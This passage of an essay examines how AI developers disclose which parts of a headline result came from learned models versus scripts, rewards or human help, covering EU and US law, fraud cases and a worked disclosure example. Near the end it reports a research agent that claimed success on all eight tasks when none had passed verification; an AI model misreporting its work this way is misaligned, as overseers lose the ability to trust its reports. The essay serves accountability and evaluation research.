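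Mohapatra and Pruthi compared 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences with a survey of 109 researchers. The researchers thought disclosure mattered most when AI had helped to design the research or had worked with little human involvement, but authors most often disclosed that AI had polished their text or edited their code. The survey was small and its respondents disagreed a lot, but the mismatch suggests that a conference that only required authors to "disclose human help" might receive thousands of sentences thanking colleagues for comments and very few about who wrote the scripts or picked the outputs.

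## What the law requires of such claims

Research standards barely apply to a company's blog posts, but the law can. New AI statutes make developers document how their systems work, including some of the relevant details about hand-engineered components, but this information mostly stays between developers and regulators. Much older laws forbid businesses to mislead customers and investors. These laws do apply to headlines, though usually only when someone is selling something.

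### Documentation under the EU AI Act

Annex IV of the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, lists the documentation required for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The list, which the European Commission reproduces online as *Annex 4*, comes close to requiring an ownership map. Developers must describe the "key design choices", "what the system is designed to optimise for", and how the software components feed into one another. They must also explain how they used or modified other companies' tools.

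Full Annex IV documentation for OpenAI Five would have covered its shaped reward and its item-buying scripts, and for AlphaChip it would have covered the commercial program that produced the rough layouts. Annex IV is weaker on human help, because it requires a description of how people labelled the data and how they will oversee the finished system, but not of whether experts gave hints or picked the best outputs.

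Few headline results would fall under Annex IV, however, because playing games and proving theorems are not high-risk uses. The Act also exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed it, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products.

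Annex XI covers general-purpose models, including large language models, and the amendments did not delay it. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must describe their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. For the most powerful models, they must also describe any relevant surrounding software, which could include a harness.

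The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models includes a form for recording this information. The form marks each item for one or more of three readers: the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator), national authorities, and companies that build products on the model. The training method and the reasons for design choices go only to the regulators, and only when they ask. The code encourages developers to publish parts of the form but does not require it. The Act itself requires a public summary of the training data, which might show that a developer used a collection of expert solutions but would not show what difference the collection made.

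### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the law's duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report covering its intended uses and the results of risk assessments. A system card with this information can serve as the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

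The California Legislature's *SB 53* does not require developers to report their rewards, scripts or expert advice. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law for not requiring independent audits or information about the sources of training data. Large developers must send the state their assessments of the risks from using models internally, but the law exempts these assessments from public-records requests.

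SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements only if they concern catastrophic risk or how a developer follows its own framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Suppose a company announced that its model had broken into a test network unaided, when a security expert had guided it. The announcement would exaggerate the model's danger, and the state could perhaps treat it as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but legislators were presumably more worried about companies that play down danger.

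New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its requirements are due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, the act largely follows California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. Like SB 53, it does not require developers to explain which components produced a result.

California may soon require a more relevant disclosure. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, write that the state's Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory reporting of how far AI research work is automated. The Governor's press release about the agency's November report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), appears to confirm this. It lists "transparency into automated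 AI R&D" among the things it calls for, in contrast to Washington's voluntary approach, but does not specify what companies would have to measure.

Pistillo and colleagues describe one possible measure, a scale of AI involvement from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy). Anthropic already uses it voluntarily and estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, where "leads" means that Claude does most of a task while people supervise and approve the output. Pistillo and colleagues want separate figures for each type of task, because an average can hide a line of research that AI runs from start to finish. Such reports would make it easier to check a claim that AI did a company's research, but they would not show who contributed what to a particular theorem or program.

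The agency's proposal is not law. Governor Gavin Newsom presented the recommendations as a blueprint for legislation, according to Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

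| Rule | What it asks about | Who sees the answers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Annex IV | Design choices, what the system optimises for, outside tools, architecture | Mainly regulators | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Annex XI | Training methods, design choices, what the model optimises for | Regulators, on request | Applies to new models |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them | The public, except for some reports to the state | Applies |
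| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | The public and the state | Starts in January 2027 |
| California agency's proposal | How far AI research is automated, among other things | Not settled | Not law |

### What counts as deceptive

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

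The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression. In its policy statement, the agency warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. So a company could not rely on a footnote or a technical paper to correct a misleading product announcement. The FTC also expects companies to have evidence for a claim before making it. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when the tool had scored 53% in tests on general text. According to the FTC, Workado had trained the tool only on academic writing. The company agreed to an order that bars it from making such claims without evidence.

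Securities law protects investors, including those who buy shares in private companies. Its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids untrue statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, or, in the Supreme Court's words, if it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

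In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* that silence alone does not violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b). A company that never discusses how its product works can therefore usually leave a hand-written script undisclosed. But if it tells investors that the product runs on a learned model without human help, omitting the script or the human involvement may make that statement a half-truth.

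### People and scripts sold as AI

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, brought such a case against Presto Automation in January 2025. Presto sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that all the units Presto deployed between November 2021 and September 2022 ran on another company's speech recognition, which Presto had not disclosed. Presto then switched to its own technology and claimed that the product eliminated human order-taking, but the vast majority of orders on units running that technology needed human intervention. In later filings, Presto put the figure at more than 70% and mentioned workers in countries such as the Philippines.

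Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop violating the law but did not fine it, taking into account Presto's cooperation and weak finances. The SEC relied partly on a provision that requires only negligence, so it did not have to prove that Presto had set out to deceive investors.

An ownership map would have exposed both problems. Investors were wrong about who owned the speech recognition, which came from another company, but it was still a learned component, so customers were getting AI. The human order-takers were a different problem because they undermined the claim that the system was automated.

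In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Each charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases on any shopping site and that people stepped in only rarely. According to the indictment, he claimed automation rates above 90% when the true rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were entering the orders by hand.

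Prosecutors also alleged that Saniger had engineers write bots to handle some purchases during the 2021 holiday season, so even the software that did this work was not the AI investors believed they had paid for. He allegedly restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and told staff that the rate was a trade secret. These allegations were not court findings. The SEC filed a parallel civil case. Nate had run out of money in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything.

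In both cases, the company made a specific claim about a product, its own records contradicted the claim, and investors had money at stake. The same was true of a simpler 2024 case, in which two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not.

### A research announcement with nothing for sale

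OpenAI's robot hand is a useful test because its announcement was misleading in places but did not advertise a product. Several groups might have wanted to complain:

| Who might complain | What they would have to show | Difficulty in the robot-hand case |
|---|---|---|
| The FTC | A misleading claim likely to affect consumers' choices | Consumers had nothing to buy |
| Customers, under California law | That they lost money or property because of the claim | OpenAI was not selling the hand |
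| A competitor, under the Lanham Act (the federal law on false advertising) | False commercial advertising that harmed its sales or reputation | No rival product lost sales to the hand |
| The SEC | A material misstatement connected with buying or selling securities | It would need to link the announcement to an investment |
| Investors, under Rule 10b-5 | The same, plus intent or recklessness, reliance on the claim, and a financial loss | Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion three months earlier |

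Researchers who wasted months on a method because they believed the publicity were harmed, and so were members of the public who came away with a false idea of AI's progress. But none of these laws is designed to compensate them.

The wording would also be hard to challenge, because "solve" is ambiguous and the blog post named the solver. The 60% success rate is easier to challenge, because it is a specific figure and the post did not connect it to the sensors. A court might well call that a half-truth, but the person suing would still need to have lost money by relying on the figure.

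When investors sue a listed company in a case that depends on the market price, the company can also argue that the full paper was public, so the price already reflected the correction. This argument depends on professional investors reading appendices, whereas the FTC assumes that consumers may stop at the headline. The FTC could therefore find that a paper's title misled consumers even if a court found that the same title and paper did not mislead the stock market.

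Courts are also reluctant to decide scientific disputes. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug company sued over a journal article that favoured a rival's treatment for premature babies. A federal appeals court in New York held that conclusions about an unsettled scientific question were not grounds for a false-advertising claim when the article described its data and methods accurately. The court also protected promotional material that repeated those conclusions faithfully. This reasoning would not cover fabricated data. An accurate paper with an overstated title is therefore probably protected, because readers can check the title against the methods. A press release that claims more than the paper does has a weaker defence.

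A research announcement is legally riskier when the company also sells a related product. Cursor's post about its browser is a harder case than the robot hand because the company expected the research to inform the software it sells. The FTC could argue that "from scratch" advertised what Cursor's agents can do. Cursor could reply that the code was public, that customers could not yet buy the system, and that nobody chose its software because of who wrote the browser's layout code.

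Raising money increases the risk further. A company that offers shares to the public files a registration statement with the SEC, and investors can sue over material errors in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic filed an amended statement in November 2026, which Pistillo and colleagues cite for the company's announcement that it may soon reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". As a research claim in a blog post, this would have few legal consequences, but once the SEC has cleared the offering, people who bought the shares could sue Anthropic over a material error in such a claim.

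## Writing a disclosure that others can check

An author can prevent most disputes about hand-engineered components with a page or two of text, much of which the team will already have in its notes. The disclosure has five parts:

1. One sentence near the top of every version of the announcement, in which the authors state what the system learned and what people or fixed code did instead.
2. An ownership map, with a row for each decision behind the result.
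3. Each component's measured contribution, or the words "not measured".
4. A log of what people did, like the interaction cards for mathematics, and the number of attempts, including those the team did not publish.
5. For each row of the map, the files or access an outsider needs to check it.

The first part takes the most judgement, because a system may have dozens of components and a headline has room for two or three. A long list can hide the one that matters, as it did with the sensor-equipped cube in OpenAI's post on the robot hand. A component belongs in the headline sentence if most readers would otherwise attribute its effect to training, and if removing it would change the result a lot or have an unknown effect. The rest can go in the map, with the largest contributions first.

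What to release depends on the component:

| Component | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Shaped reward | The reward code, with every amount |
| Limits on actions | The filter code, and whether it removes legal actions or only impossible ones |
| Scripts and outside software | The source code, or the name and version, with one complete input file |
| Prompts | The exact text, including any assistant's standing instructions |
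| Harness | The code, tool list and stopping rule, at a fixed version |
| Human help | A dated log with the original messages |
| Runs | Traces of every attempt |

These items are of little use if they are vague. Ding and colleagues accept a code repository only if it includes the environment, scripts and data needed to rerun the result. They want a trace to contain the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, and rule out screenshots and selected transcripts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for a digest of the software environment because a label such as "latest" can later refer to different software. They also ask for the date of the run because companies sometimes replace the model behind a name without announcing it.

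### A worked example

Suppose that a company uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to fix software bugs, and tests it on 200 bugs from public projects. Hidden tests, which neither the model nor the harness can see, determine whether each fix works. All the figures here are invented. A weak announcement might read:

> Our new model has learned to find and fix real software bugs on its own. It solved 74% of a demanding test, using standard developer tools and multiple attempts. Full details are in our technical report.

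A reader would probably credit the new training with all 148 fixes and assume that the model located the bugs. "Multiple attempts" could mean two or two thousand, and the company doesn't disclose who or what chose among them. A good version begins:

> Reinforcement learning raised the number of bugs our agent fixed from 96 to 148 out of 200. The model writes the fixes, while other software picks the files the model reads first and chooses one of its eight attempts.

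If there is room for only one sentence, the second is the one to keep, with the score added. The ownership map follows:

| Decision | Who or what makes it | Bugs lost without it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to change in the code | Learned model | 52 without the new training | Both versions of the model |
| Which of eight attempts to submit | Fixed code, using each project's public tests | 36 | All eight attempts, with test results |
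| Which files to read first | Outside software that ranks files | 26 | Its version, and its ranking for each bug |
| The order of work: reproduce, locate, fix, test | Engineers, in the system prompt | Not measured | The full prompt |
| Whether to retry a failed command | Fixed code, up to three times | Not measured | Harness code |
| What earned a reward in training | The designers: 1 for a working fix, 0.1 for code that runs | Not measured, since it would require retraining | Reward code |

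The company also publishes the full results for the two largest hand-engineered components:

| | One attempt | Eight attempts, with fixed code choosing |
|---|---|---|
| No file ranking | 84 | 122 |
| File ranking | 112 | 148 |

Together these components add 64 fixes. The interaction is $148-112-122+84=-2$, so they barely overlap, and the losses in the map are a fair guide to what each one adds. A script with no model, which undid the latest change to the top-ranked file, fixed nine bugs. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the full system fixed 145, 148 and 151 bugs in its three. With only 200 bugs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 68% to 80%.

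The log of human work is short:

> Engineers rewrote the prompt 14 times, using 50 practice bugs. We ran the full test four times with earlier harnesses, which fixed between 101 and 139 bugs, and we changed the harness each time. In the final three runs, an engineer restarted 11 of 4,800 attempts after a server failed. Nobody gave the model a hint about any bug. On 50 new bugs that we had not examined, the final system fixed 35.

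The four earlier tests matter because the engineers may have fitted the harness to these bugs. A 70% success rate on new bugs suggests that any such fitting was slight, though 50 bugs are too few to be sure.

An outsider can use the published attempts to check how the fixed code chose among them. At least one of the eight attempts worked for 161 bugs, so the fixed code failed to choose a working fix for 13 of them. If the company had given that code access to the hidden tests, the score would have been 161, and the phrase "multiple attempts" would have described that method too.

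Small groups may be unable to afford these experiments in full. At a hypothetical price of $0.40 an attempt, a full run costs $640. The one-attempt figures need no extra runs, because they are averages over attempts the team has already made. Two further tests, one without file ranking and one with the earlier model, cost $3,840 for three full runs of each. One run of each on 50 bugs costs $320, which is enough to detect a component that accounts for most of the score, but not one with a small effect. A group that can't afford that can write "not measured". The map, the prompt and the log take only time to write.

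A company that thinks only the result matters can drop the claim about learning and announce that "our bug-fixing service fixed 148 of 200 bugs, at $3.20 each". This announcement is accurate without mentioning components, but it doesn't support a claim that the model has learned to find bugs.

### Rewriting the Rubik's cube announcement

By the same rule, OpenAI's title, "Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand", and the opening sentence of its post would become:

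> Turning a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand
>
> We've trained two neural networks to locate a Rubik's Cube and turn its faces with a robot hand. Ordinary software supplies the moves, and sensors in the cube measure the angle of each face.

The title does not have to mention the solver, because "turning" describes what the policy learned. "Ordinary software supplies the moves" is true of both the Kociemba solver and the program that generated the scramble for the ten trials. The sensors belong in the opening sentence because the success rates depended on them. The motion-capture system that tracked the fingertips can stay in the map, since few readers would think the claim covers how the hand tracks its own fingers.

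The new sentence is longer and less exciting. OpenAI could have avoided mentioning the sensors by reporting the camera-only trials instead, but then it would have had to say that the hand never finished the sequence in those trials.

### What three published designs would expose

Authors don't have to start from nothing, because three of the 2026 papers on disclosure include a design that others can adopt.

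Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote their disclosure schema after finding two reports whose scores for nominally the same model, on the same programming test, differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with the reports and the code but still could not decide which score to cite, because the two teams had used different harnesses. Their schema is a file with five fields for each result: the exact test and grader, the harness, the model's settings (including how many times it tried each task), the cost, and a count of each kind of failure.

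Ding and colleagues offer a checklist for reviewers of papers about AI research systems. They had counted five of its eight items in their audit: where people gave input, the code, the seeds or traces, how the authors checked that a finding was new, and how many attempts they made and how they chose among them. The other three are the source and tuning of the baseline, an evaluator independent of the system, and hypotheses registered before the experiment.

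The validity card of Zhang and colleagues assesses a benchmark, the test behind a score. Each item gets "pass", "fail" or "not probed", and fixed rules turn the results into the strongest claim that a score on this benchmark can support. A claim about the model's capability needs three passes:

- The scorer must give correct work a higher score than empty, invented or duplicated work.
- The ownership condition must hold.
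- Anyone must be able to repeat the run exactly.

If the scorer passes but the harness makes some of the decisions, the score supports only a claim about the model and harness together. An item nobody has probed never counts as a pass.

The designs would expose different false claims:

| Misleading claim | Five-field schema | Reviewer checklist | Validity card |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model did it", when fixed code made the decisions | Only if someone reads the harness code | Only if someone reads the code | Yes |
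| A score from eight attempts, presented as one attempt | Yes | Yes | Only if the map includes the choice of attempt |
| "Unaided", when an expert gave hints | No | Yes | No |
| "Discovered by itself", when the reward paid for the behaviour | No | No | No |
| A high score that invented output would also earn | No | No | Yes |
| "Our model is better", when the harnesses differed | Yes | Partly, through the item on baselines | Yes |
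| "New", when people had already published the result | No | Yes | No |

An author could complete all three without mentioning a shaped reward. The schema and the card cover what happens during a test, after training has finished. Ding and colleagues observe that developers of research agents typically release the policy and the training data but no specification of the reward that others could rerun. But their checklist has no item for this specification, so an author should add one.

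The validity card also has no place to record human help. Zhang and colleagues assign each decision to the model or the harness, which suits an automated test but leaves out the hint that Gemini received while playing Pokémon. Adding "a person" and "outside software" as possible answers would fix this.

However, only the card includes a test of the scorer, which can reveal problems even in a good benchmark. τ-bench, the customer-service test, has a sound scorer, but Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would pass five of its 115 retail tasks. Any author can run this check by submitting an empty answer.

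The card's third condition may be too strict because, read literally, it would bar claims about most leading models. Commercial models can give different replies to identical requests, and two of the eight that Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, did not support the setting that reduces this variation. A reasonable substitute is to publish every trace and the spread of results over several runs, as in the bug-fixing example.

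### Letting the evaluation code write it

People still have to fill in these forms. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit found only omissions. They infer that stricter peer review would help little, because reviewers would be looking for details that nobody had written down. They recommend having the evaluation code record those details automatically.

Their reasoning is plausible. By the time a reviewer asks which version of the harness produced a score, the team may no longer know, but the code has that information while it runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi published about 30 lines of code for each of two open-source harnesses. The added code writes the five fields to a file at the end of every run. Once a team has added it, each further disclosure takes almost no work, and the team can use the files to reconstruct its own old experiments. The bug-fixing company's file would record eight attempts per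 bug, regardless of what the company announced.

Before publishing, a press office could also use a program to compare the announcement with the file. Zhang and colleagues use a similar check, a "number guard" that rejects any figure in an automatically written summary if the figure is not in the audit's data.

A language model can also fill in part of the ownership map. Zhang and colleagues used one to identify who made each decision from the code of three harnesses, and it got 13 or 14 of 15 right in each of three attempts. These were the team's own reference harnesses, so unfamiliar code might be harder, and the team has a person confirm the answers. The agent under test should not produce the record, though. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which a research agent reported success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification.

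Automatic records also have gaps. The program that checks the five-field files detects missing fields but accepts absurd values, such as a temperature (the setting that controls how varied a model's replies are) of 999. Code can't record a hint that an expert gave in conversation, and a team can delete the files from its bad runs, although a dated public list of planned runs would make deletions visible. We have no direct evidence yet that automatic files improve disclosure, since the argument is based on one auditor's reading of twelve papers.

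Benchmark organisers could find out without waiting for the laboratories to agree. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that organisers accept a file with each score, show on the leaderboard which fields it fills, and group results that used the same harness. A company that disclosed its eight attempts would then be listed beside rivals whose blank fields were visible, which would reduce the penalty for honesty.

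### When a component is secret

A company may refuse to publish a component because competitors could copy it. This is a better reason to withhold the component's files than to leave its row out of the map. A competitor learns little from a row that reads "fixed code chooses one of eight attempts", although the formula for choosing may be valuable. The company can publish the row, keep the formula private and let an outside inspector check that the row is true.

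Anthropic has started to use inspectors in this way for its safety work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some relevant information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive, so the company gives outside evaluators private access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. For example, the team at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now has "employee-like access".

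METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what such an inspection can achieve. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

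METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have more reason to trust a reviewer who can publish disagreements than one who can only approve.

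Everyone else still has to trust METR's account. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to share the full report. She accepted in her letter that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". An inspector can at least judge whether the redactions are reasonable. METR (2025) received both the redacted and the full drafts of an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked.

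The inspector's independence depends on who controls publication. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 13 October 2026). Weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Another person told Reuters that the information a laboratory wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The same overlap could occur with a capability claim if the secret formula is the main reason for the score.

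Replies from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that terms for evaluators vary. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could reveal when it had made large cuts.

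Funding is another difficulty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

All these inspections concern safety, and an inspector would need far less access to check a single row of an ownership map. A confidential row should name the inspector, state who paid and what the inspector saw, and make clear whether the inspector could publish a disagreement. For the bug-fixing agent, it might read:

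> Fixed code chooses which of eight attempts to submit, using the projects' public tests. The formula is confidential. We paid an outside firm to check the code. The firm read it, confirmed that it cannot access the hidden tests, and reran it on 100 bugs. The firm was free to publish its findings without our approval.
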